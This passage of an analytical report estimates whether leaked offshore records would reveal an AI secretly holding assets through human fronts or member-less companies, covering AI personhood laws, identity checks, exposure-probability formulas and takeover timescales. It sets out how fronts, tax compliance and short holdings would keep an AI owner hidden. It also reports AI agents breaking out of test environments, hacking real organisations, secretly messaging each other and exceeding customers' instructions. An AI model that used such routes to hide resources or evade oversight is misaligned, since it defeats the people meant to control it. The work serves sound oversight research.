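A single yearly rate of exposure cannot describe both groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting immediately exposes 70 of 100 hidden owners and that the other 30 each face a 2% chance of exposure per year. About 25 would still be hidden after ten years and 20 after twenty. An analyst who saw only the ten-year result might infer a constant rate of 13% a year and predict that six would still be hidden after twenty years.

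Past periods of hidden ownership therefore overestimate how long someone with an account in their own name in a participating country would now stay hidden from the tax office. They are still a reasonable starting estimate for an owner behind a company in a country that shares little information. The CRS does little to expose either owner to the public.

Tax authorities could estimate how much hidden wealth CRS reports miss by comparing the reports with newly leaked files. The provider data that North Rhine-Westphalia bought in 2025 may allow this if it covers years after 2017. Investigators could count how many of the German owners in the files appeared in CRS reports and how many had declared their assets. They could also look at where the others kept theirs.

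## Whether leaked records would reveal an AI as the owner

The owners whom leaks have exposed so far were people, with names that a reporter or tax inspector could look up. An AI principal has no passport or tax number, so a leak might not expose it in the same way. The optimistic argument that it would has five premises:

1. To hold property or money in a bank, an AI has to rely on human record holders.
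2. Record holders' files leak.
3. The leaked files identify whoever is in control.
4. Someone recognises this and looks further.
5. Exposure costs the AI the asset.

The argument needs all five premises, so its conclusion can't be more likely than the least likely of them. The weakest is that the files identify whoever is in control, because they would probably name a front, a person who poses as the real owner. No published work appears to make the whole argument. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) comes closest and analyzes how investigators could detect companies that software controls. Most of the reasoning about an AI owner is therefore inference from human cases and company law.

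### Companies without human members

An AI can't hold assets in its own name, but a company can, and some legal scholars think a company could exist with no human owner.

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) argues that software could control a limited liability company (LLC), a common American form of company whose owners are called members. A founder would set up an LLC with an operating agreement that commits it to act on the software's output, and would then withdraw. If the company survives without members, the software controls a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and go to court.

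Matt Scherer, Bayern's main critic, expects courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. He argues that this would go against the statute's intent and structure, even if its wording seemed to allow it. Bayern replies that company law has accepted such changes before. Single-owner companies once looked like a loophole and are now routine. He adds that software could gain similar control over an LLC that still has members. One permissive state would be enough, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that registered it.

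That last reply is stronger within the United States than abroad, because it is unclear how far other countries would tolerate new uses of a foreign company form (Oxford Law Blogs, 2016). Bayern and Scherer are also predicting what judges would do, so a ruling in any state would be better evidence than their readings of the statutes.

LoPucki accepts that software can lawfully control a company and considers this a serious danger. He concludes that most types of company in most countries would allow it. Indian companies are an exception because they must have a board of human directors. But such rules do not guarantee that anyone checks. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, yet in August 2017 its website still listed a corporation with no directors as in good standing.

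The dispute matters less to an investigator than it might seem, because a company without members would still appear in a registry, usually in a registered agent's files, and in a bank's files if it had an account. Those files could leak like any others. The investigator would mainly lack a human member to question.

### State laws on AI personhood and property

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine American state legislatures that have introduced or passed measures denying that AI can be conscious, be a legal person or have moral status. The table lists the main ones. The Tennessee entry comes from FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, the Missouri entry from Didonna's *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (2026), the Kentucky entry from James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*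 (2026), and the Ohio entry from the legislature's summary, Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

| State | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Denies AI legal personhood |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Denies AI legal personhood |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Stops courts and government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in state law |
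| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026 | Denies AI legal personhood |
| Ohio | In a House committee in April 2026 | Bars AI from owning property or leading a business |
| Missouri | Senate committee hearing in March 2026 | Bars AI from holding title to property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager |
| Kentucky | Proposed in September 2026 | Denies AI legal personhood and stops people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability |

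The Oklahoma bill passed 94 to 2 but seems to have stalled. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a law on technology in schools as one of the state's few AI measures.

The four laws in force concern whether an AI is a person, not who may direct a company. Tennessee's law does not treat software as a person, but an LLC still is one, so the law does not clearly prevent software from directing an LLC. The Ohio and Missouri bills would bar an AI from managing a company as well as from owning property. None of these measures would stop a person from holding an asset as a front and privately following an AI's instructions.

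Some scholars want the law to recognise companies run by AI, partly so that someone is accountable for what the AI does. Brensing (2026), in *Legal Personhood as Functional Instrument*, proposes limited legal personhood for advanced AI systems, which would operate through companies set up for a defined purpose. Arbel (2026) and his co-authors suggest an "A-corp", a company that AIs run but humans own, so that every action the AI takes can be traced to a human owner. If a country adopted either plan, its registry might record openly that an AI ran a company, but an AI with a reason to hide would also have a reason to avoid that registry.

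The main exception to the claim that an AI needs human record holders is wealth that no bank or registry records, such as some crypto-assets. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, issue their own identities on a blockchain and trade without any human sponsor. An AI could in principle hold crypto-assets in this way, and a leak from a law firm would not reveal them. Houses, company shares and bank deposits, the kinds of asset in the offshore leaks, still need a record holder, and so do most exchanges of crypto-assets for ordinary money.

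### AI systems and identity checks

An AI might not need a front if it could open an account in the name of an invented person. *RepliBench*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, tests whether an AI system could copy itself and keep running outside human control. One of its tests simulates the identity check that banks use. AISI tested seven leading models, and all of them failed that check. It concluded that they would struggle to use the traditional financial system "without human enablers", but it expected later models to do much better.

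AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that success rates on 11 of the wider set of tests rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. Models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power. The combined score does not show whether any model passed the identity check, and AISI warns that its tests are simpler than the real tasks. But AI systems have become far more capable since early 2025, so the failures from that time are poor evidence that an identity check would stop one now.

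By autumn 2026, AI agents were using real bank accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that banks had detected agents operating in customers' accounts. According to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026), customers had generally supplied the login details, though some agents appeared to go beyond what the customers had asked for. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account, introduced by the payments company Ant International, that agents can use within set permissions.

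These cases show that an AI can move money through an account without passing an identity check, but not that it can hold an account for years with no human behind it. If an AI used an invented person as the account's owner, that could help investigators, because a tax office that looked for the owner would find that no such person existed, whereas it would find a real person who was acting as a front.

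### Whom a leaked file would name

Past leaks support the claim that record holders' files leak. A breach usually exposes a firm's files in bulk, so the records of an AI's company would be at about the same risk as those of the firm's other clients. It is much less certain that anyone reading those records would discover that an AI was the owner.

The first obstacle to finding an AI owner in leaked records is the forms used to record ownership. Under the Financial Action Task Force's definition, a beneficial owner "is always a natural person", according to a World Bank study that LoPucki quotes. A bank clerk who follows the rules will therefore keep asking until the form has a human name on it, even if no human is in control.

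LoPucki argues that if a company run by software had to disclose its beneficial owner, it could either admit that no human controls it or falsely name someone. An AI trying to keep its assets would have little reason to admit that no human is in control.

Better record-keeping normally helps investigators, as it did with the HSBC files, but careful checks could hinder them if the owner were an AI. The bank would collect the passport, address and tax number of the person fronting for the AI, and a reporter who later read the file would see a complete record with no obvious reason to doubt it. The share of human owners named in a provider's files is therefore a poor guide to the chance that those files would reveal an AI.

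Less careful providers might have no reliable name for the owner. LoPucki describes an experiment in which researchers led by the political scientist J.C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 providers in 181 countries. Almost half of the providers did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. The experiment took place before 2018, and several countries have since tightened their rules. But the leaks contain many files from that period, which show how much a file's contents depend on the provider.

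Forms have often named the wrong owner even when the real owner was human, as when Harald Joachim von der Goltz named his mother as the owner. Prosecutors needed seized papers and the help of Evatt Tamine, the lawyer who managed Robert Brockman's offshore entities, to argue that Brockman controlled his family's trust.

### What else the file would contain

The best reply to the objection that a provider's file would name only a front is that the file includes much more than the ownership form. An internal email may point to an owner whom the shareholder records omit, as happened with Rafael Caro Quintero's company. An AI principal would also have to give instructions, approve payments and answer the provider's questions. An investigator might notice decisions that the named owner lacked the knowledge to make, or payments for computing that the company had no obvious need for.

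This reply has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to read the correspondence, and reporters can most easily search a leak for names and dates. Second, oddities in a file are poor evidence of an AI in particular. An investigator who realised that the named owner was not in charge would suspect a hidden human, since that has been the explanation in past cases.

Investigators who suspected the wrong owner could still find the real one, because they would next question the front. According to the World Bank study, front men "usually give up, confess, and cooperate when the police come after them". The finding does not cover professional service providers, whose job is to represent clients. Tamine, a professional, cooperated only after a police search.

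A front can reveal only what they know, however. Tamine knew who gave him orders, but a front who had only exchanged messages with an AI might sincerely tell the police that the client was human. The front's phone, email account and payment records would give investigators new leads, but it could take them much longer to establish that the client was software. Reporters, who lack police powers, might never be able to establish it.

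Banks and providers may keep better evidence in future. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks, modelled on banks' existing "know your customer" checks. A firm would record who operates an AI agent, which legal person is responsible for it, and the agent's software version, spending limits and logs. Another paper, *SoK* (2026), notes that current rules assume a human account holder and that chains of payments between agents could obscure the beneficial owner. It recommends recording an agent's reasoning as well as its transactions.

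Such logs would help investigators more than another name on a form, because they could show whether the human or the software was giving the instructions. They are still mostly a proposal. Two industry leaders told a banking conference in June that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). The checks would also work best on agents whose operators registered them honestly.

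The claim that files identify whoever is in control therefore holds only in a weaker form. A leaked file would probably lead investigators to a human who knows something about the arrangement, and it might contain signs that someone else was in charge, but it would seldom be enough alone to identify an AI. Researchers could test this by giving experienced investigators realistic provider files, some about companies that software directed, and counting how many of those companies they picked out.

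### Whether anyone would look further

Reporters tend to start with prominent people, so they might take no interest in a front with an ordinary name. LoPucki adds that missing ownership information would not make a company run by software look suspicious, because so many other companies lack it too.

An AI also lacks several things that have exposed human owners. A divorce seems to have exposed Robert Smith, and the Marcos couple's modest lawful income helped to prove the case against them. An AI has no spouse or salary, and it doesn't buy yachts or leave an estate for its children to dispute.

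Its front, however, may have all of these. On paper the assets belong to the front, so they could come up in the front's divorce, bankruptcy or inheritance. Unlike the AI, the front also has a home tax authority, and undeclared income in a Common Reporting Standard (CRS) report would give that authority the usual reason to investigate. If the front declares everything and pays the tax, the report will match the tax return, and the main official check on foreign accounts will find nothing wrong. Tax enforcement would then do little to expose an AI principal, though it exposed many of the human owners in the leaks.

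An AI that holds offshore assets also depends on people who could expose it: a front, and probably lawyers, bankers and contractors. Any of them could report it, demand more money or fall out with the others. Human owners face the same risk, but they can also rely on relatives and old friends, and can threaten to go to court. An AI might be able to pay well, but it would have no family ties or long personal history with the people it relied on.

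An AI has to run on computers, which creates a trail that a human owner does not leave. The company that supplies the computers keeps records of the account, payments and traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives an example of what such records can show. On 28 July 2026, during a test of cyber skills, AISI's security staff noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems and found that AI agents in the test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

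The incident is encouraging because the staff spotted the transfers and traced them to the agents. But the staff worked at an institute that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, and the institute controlled the systems involved. A commercial computing company with a huge number of customers would be less likely to notice a customer that paid its bills and caused no trouble. The company's records would also have to be combined with those of a bank or provider before anyone could link the AI to an asset.

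Signs that software is operating a bank account will probably become less useful as evidence. Once many customers use AI agents, such an account will no longer stand out, and investigators will have to show that the AI is acting for itself rather than for the account holder. Some agents have already gone beyond their customers' instructions, which suggests that the difference will not always be clear.

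### What exposure would cost the AI

Many human owners lost nothing after a leak because they owned their assets lawfully. An AI would be in a weaker position because it has no title to the asset, and its front would learn from the exposure that the law doesn't protect the arrangement. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that under American agency law, only a person can be a principal, the party for whom an agent acts. The front might keep the asset, because an AI, unlike a human owner, could not sue in its own name to recover it.

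If the AI acted through a company of the kind Bayern describes, the company could sue and be sued, and Bayern notes that the state or other parties might ask a court to dissolve it. If the company failed to respond to a lawsuit, it would risk losing by default. Hiring a lawyer would help, but a judge might then ask who was instructing the lawyer.

The authorities might still have no grounds to take the asset. A person may lawfully own a company and follow a computer's advice on how to run it. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no jurisdiction has created a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. Prosecutors would probably have to rely on a more familiar offence, such as theft, tax evasion or a false statement to a bank. If the money was honestly earned and the front had paid tax on it, exposure might bring only publicity.

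The Ohio bill would address part of this problem by giving a court a legal owner to deal with. *Ohio House Bill 469*, a commentary on the bill, quotes a clause that attributes all assets associated with an AI system to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. But the clause could give the assets to a developer who had lost control of the system, or to an accomplice who had knowingly helped it. The commentary also raises the question of how the bill's ban on AI in management would apply to companies from states that allow it.

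Criminal penalties would work mainly through the people involved, since software, as LoPucki observes, can't go to prison and need not fear capture. A front can be imprisoned and probably fears being caught. The Kentucky proposal would stop a front from using the AI as a shield from criminal liability. That would give a front already under suspicion a good reason to cooperate, but it might give one whom nobody suspected a reason to keep quiet.

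An AI would therefore probably lose an exposed asset more often than human owners have, provided investigators established that the AI controlled it. If they identified only the front, the AI could keep directing the asset for as long as the front cooperated. Assets held in other people's names might not be affected. Eduard Seidel's conviction for bribery did not lead prosecutors to his Swiss accounts, and investigators who found one of an AI's fronts could likewise miss the others.

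## Estimating how long an AI's ownership could stay hidden

Three quantities determine how likely a leak is to expose an AI principal: the number of record holders (*k*), the yearly breach rate of each (*h*) and the chance that the leaked files identify whoever is in control (*q*). Over *T* years, the chance of exposure is:

*q* × (1 − e^(−*khT*))

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one record holder has a breach. Suppose an intermediary, a provider, a bank and an auditor each keep a file on the AI's company, and each has a breach rate of 1.3% a year. The chance of at least one breach is about 10% over two years and 65% over 20. If the files identify the owner in a quarter of cases, the chance that a leak exposes the AI is about 2.5% over two years and 16% over 20.

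These inputs are illustrative. The 1.3% rate is higher than the 0.4–1% that rough counts for BVI agents and Swiss banks suggest, and the one-quarter figure is a guess. After its first leak, Mossack Fonseca could name the owners of about 30% of its active companies, and those owners were human. An AI owner would probably be harder to identify, because even a complete file would list the AI's front.

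Multiplying by *q* also assumes that either all four files would identify the AI or none would. That is reasonable if the AI uses one front, because that person's passport would be in every file. If each file had an independent 25% chance of identifying the AI, the 20-year figure would be 21%, but the two-year figure would hardly change.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time.

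| Change to the example | Leak exposes the AI within 2 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 16% |
| Breach rate of 0.13% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Breach rate of 0.4% | 0.8% | 7% |
| Breach rate of 1% | 1.9% | 14% |
| One record holder | 0.6% | 6% |
| Eight record holders | 4.7% | 22% |
| Files identify the AI in 5% of cases | 0.5% | 3% |
| Files identify the AI in 90% of cases | 9% | 58% |

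Over two years, the result is close to *q* × *k* × *h* × *T*, so doubling any input nearly doubles it. Over 20 years, extra record holders and higher breach rates add less, because at least one record holder has probably already lost its files. Raising *h* by 10% then raises the result by only about 5%, while raising *q* by 10% still raises it by 10%.

The chance of identification therefore matters most for a long holding. It is also the least certain input, because analysts can count breaches but nobody appears to have tested how often investigators recognise an AI from a provider's file. The chance also depends on what the investigator needs to establish. It might be near 90% for finding the front in a well-kept file, but 5% or less for proving from the file alone that software was in control.

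*q* also limits what leaks can achieve. If it is a quarter, three out of four AI holdings would survive every leak, however long they lasted, so an estimate based on leaks alone would have no median hidden period. Something else would have to end the secrecy, such as a front who confesses or a computing company that looks into an account. If these other routes exposed holdings at a steady rate *g* per year, the chance that a holding was still hidden after *T* years would be:

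[1 − *q*(1 − e^(−*khT*))] × e^(−*gT*)

With an invented *g* of 5%, leaks would shorten the median hidden period from about 14 years to about 11 and a half.

### When record holders lose their files together

The formula assumes that record holders lose their files independently. That assumption fails if they share a supplier or if one person collects files from several of them. A single source reportedly supplied the files of all 14 Pandora providers. According to ADVANT Beiten, one whistleblower likewise supplied the provider data that North Rhine-Westphalia bought in December 2025.

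Let *c* be the part of the breach rate that comes from events that hit all the record holders at once. The yearly rate at which at least one of them loses its files is then no longer *kh* but:

*c* + *k*(*h* − *c*)

If half of the 1.3% comes from shared events, this rate falls from 5.2% to 3.25% a year. The chance of a breach over 20 years drops from 65% to 48%, and the chance that a leak exposes the AI drops from 16% to 12%. If all four firms kept their only files with the same storage company, they would count as one record holder, and the chance of exposure would be 6%.

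Sharing a storage company can raise the risk of exposure. If the four firms also keep their own copies, the storage company is a fifth record holder, with its own staff and security flaws. A breach there would also give investigators all four files at once, and a payment in the bank's file might help explain an email in the provider's.

### Why leaks threaten long holdings more than short ones

The formula counts a breach from the moment someone copies the files, but exposure has often come years later. In the best-documented bank cases, the delay was two to six years. If the delay is *d* years, *T* becomes *T* − *d*, and the chance of exposure is zero until *d* years have passed. The table applies a two-year delay to the original example.

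| Length of holding | At least one breach | Leak exposes the AI, no delay | Leak exposes the AI, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 2 years | 10% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 5 years | 23% | 6% | 4% |
| 10 years | 41% | 10% | 9% |
| 20 years | 65% | 16% | 15% |

The delay removes all the risk for a two-year holding but lowers it by only about one percentage point for a 20-year holding. Leaks therefore threaten an owner who needs to keep an asset for decades much more than one who uses it briefly. A later leak could still show what a short-lived company had paid for, which would help investigators work out what had happened, but too late to prevent it.

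The leaks that reporters already have are unlikely to expose an AI owner, because most of the files end by 2022, before an AI system could plausibly have run a company. Records of an AI owner would have to come from a future leak.

### How long an AI would need

Published accounts of AI takeover rarely specify how long an AI would have to keep property hidden, but some give timescales for the events they describe. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers three speeds at which machines might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an AI starts working against its developer in 2027 and wipes out most of humanity in 2030.

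In the original example, a three-year holding would have a 3.6% chance of being exposed by a leak, or 1.3% with a two-year delay. But the AI in the Kokotajlo scenario gains power mainly because its developer and the US government trust it, so it hardly needs secret property. Hidden ownership matters more in scenarios where an AI has escaped its developer's control and has to pay for its own computers.

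The AI systems known to have acted without permission did so for much less than 20 years, and the longest period in reports from 2026 seems to be months. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out* reports that several agents at OpenAI left each other messages for months without anyone noticing. These agents are not known to have owned anything, so the case shows only how long unauthorised activity can go unnoticed at a company that builds AI. If an AI needed a bank account for six months, leaks from banks and providers would almost certainly come after it had stopped needing the account.

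The 20-year figures apply to a slow takeover, in which an AI builds up property over decades. Even then, leaks alone would probably not expose the AI's ownership, unless the files were much more likely to identify an AI than the example assumes.

### Whether AI will raise the breach rate

Breach rates from past decades reflect what human employees and intruders could do, but AI systems can now break into computers too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models also hacked three organizations on their own*). The models had escaped an isolated test environment through a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

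Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports that Claude models had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. One model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before it was removed. Anthropic blamed a failure to seal the test environment, so its models, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to break out. AISI had a similar incident that month. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that the agents involved ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

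These incidents are strong evidence that AI systems can break into real organisations without anyone choosing the target. They are weaker evidence that offshore files will be breached more often, because the models were taking hacking tests and were not known to be looking for ownership records. The breach rate would rise only if someone wanted a provider's files and used AI to get them, which criminals, governments and activists might all have reasons to do. Mossack Fonseca's outdated client portal suggests that some providers would be easy targets.

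Providers can use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses. Large banks will probably do this sooner than small company agents, so the gap in risk between them may widen. It is too early to say how the average risk will change, because the incidents are only months old and past leaks often took years to come to light.

A higher breach rate has the same effect in the formula as a longer holding. If AI raised *h* tenfold, to 13% a year, an AI principal would face a 65% chance of a breach and a 16% chance of exposure after two years instead of 20. Over 20 years a breach would be almost certain, but the chance of exposure would reach only 25%, because the leaked files would be no more likely to identify the AI.

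A tenfold rise in intrusions would raise the total breach rate less than tenfold, because employees caused some of the past breaches. If outsiders caused a fifth of them, for example, the total rate would rise from 1.3% to about 3.6%, and the chance of exposure would be about 6% over two years and 24% over 20. Nobody knows outsiders' true share, because the source of most provider leaks is anonymous.

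### How AI changes the reading of leaked files

AI can also shorten the delay between a breach and exposure. Reporters worked on the Panama Papers for about a year before publishing. *From the Panama Papers to an intelligence service for your own business* (2016) reports that Ambiverse, a company founded by computer scientists from Germany's Max Planck Society, later used software to analyse the data in a few hours and found new results. This comparison overstates the time saved, because the reporters also had to check what they found and understand the people involved.

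GIJN's *Passports Are Key to Uncovering Offshore Secrecy* describes a newer tool, which uses a model that ICIJ and researchers in Norway trained to find passports in leaked files. Reporters used to search for phrases such as "place of birth" and then spend weeks looking through the results. The tool turns each page into an image, detects any passport and reads the coded lines at the bottom. It can process up to 500 pages a minute on one machine, or a million pages in about 33 hours.

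In one investigation, ICIJ narrowed more than 110,000 documents to 75,000 that contained images. The model picked out about 1,000 likely passports, and journalists checked each one three times. After removing duplicates and pages that showed no country, they had about 500 different passports. ICIJ estimates that the model finds every passport and that 14% of the images it selects are not passports. The estimate that it finds every passport comes from documents that people had already labelled, so the model may miss some in a new leak with worse scans.

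This tool would help much less with an AI principal, because it would find only the front's passport.

German authorities use similar methods. Holger Münch, head of the Federal Criminal Police Office, said in a statement published by idw, a science news service, that AI was the only way to evaluate the Panama Papers quickly and efficiently. The Hesse finance ministry's *Ankauf und Auswertung der Pandora Papers durch die Hessische Steuerverwaltung* (2023) describes an AI unit that the state set up in Kassel in 2019. Its software organises leaked files, identifies taxpayers and compares them with tax records. It also searches for connections that investigators had not thought to look for, which is closer to what finding an AI would require.

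In late 2025, North Rhine-Westphalia's financial crime office was developing a prototype with the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, according to PwC. The prototype used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model searches the files for relevant passages and bases its answers on them. *NRW nutzt eigene KI für Finanzermittlungen* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the state was using its own AI system to analyse digital evidence.

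Software could read all the correspondence in a leak, which nobody had time to do in past investigations. It might detect that a company's named owner never made a decision, or that instructions arrived at all hours in the same style. But GIJN has found that AI is most useful to reporters for clearly defined tasks with strong human oversight. Finding a passport is such a task, and researchers had plenty of passports to train the model on. They have no confirmed files on companies that an AI secretly owned, so they would have to train it on invented examples, which might not resemble real ones.

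Faster reading also removes only part of the delay. Software would not have shortened the years Kieber took to sell the LGT data. Reporters had already read the Pandora Papers when Hesse offered to analyse them on 4 October 2021, the day after their publication, but Hesse did not finish buying the data until June 2023, 20 months later.

If AI cut the total delay from two years to six months, the chance that a leak exposed a two-year holding would rise from zero to about 2%. For a 20-year holding, it would rise only from 15% to 16%. Faster reading matters most for short holdings, which leaks are least likely to expose. Better identification would raise the chance of exposure for holdings of any length. If software doubled the share of files that identified the AI owner to one half, the 20-year chance in the original example would double to 32%.

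Investigators still have to follow up the leads that software finds. By July 2023 Hesse had passed on material from earlier leaks more than 47,000 times to authorities in Germany and abroad. That work had led to 94 criminal cases and about €75 million in additional tax and penalties. There were far fewer cases than referrals partly because many of the people named had presumably done nothing wrong, but also because each case takes a lot of work. A lead to an AI principal would compete for the same investigators' time, and if the front had paid the tax, a tax office would have little reason to prioritize it.
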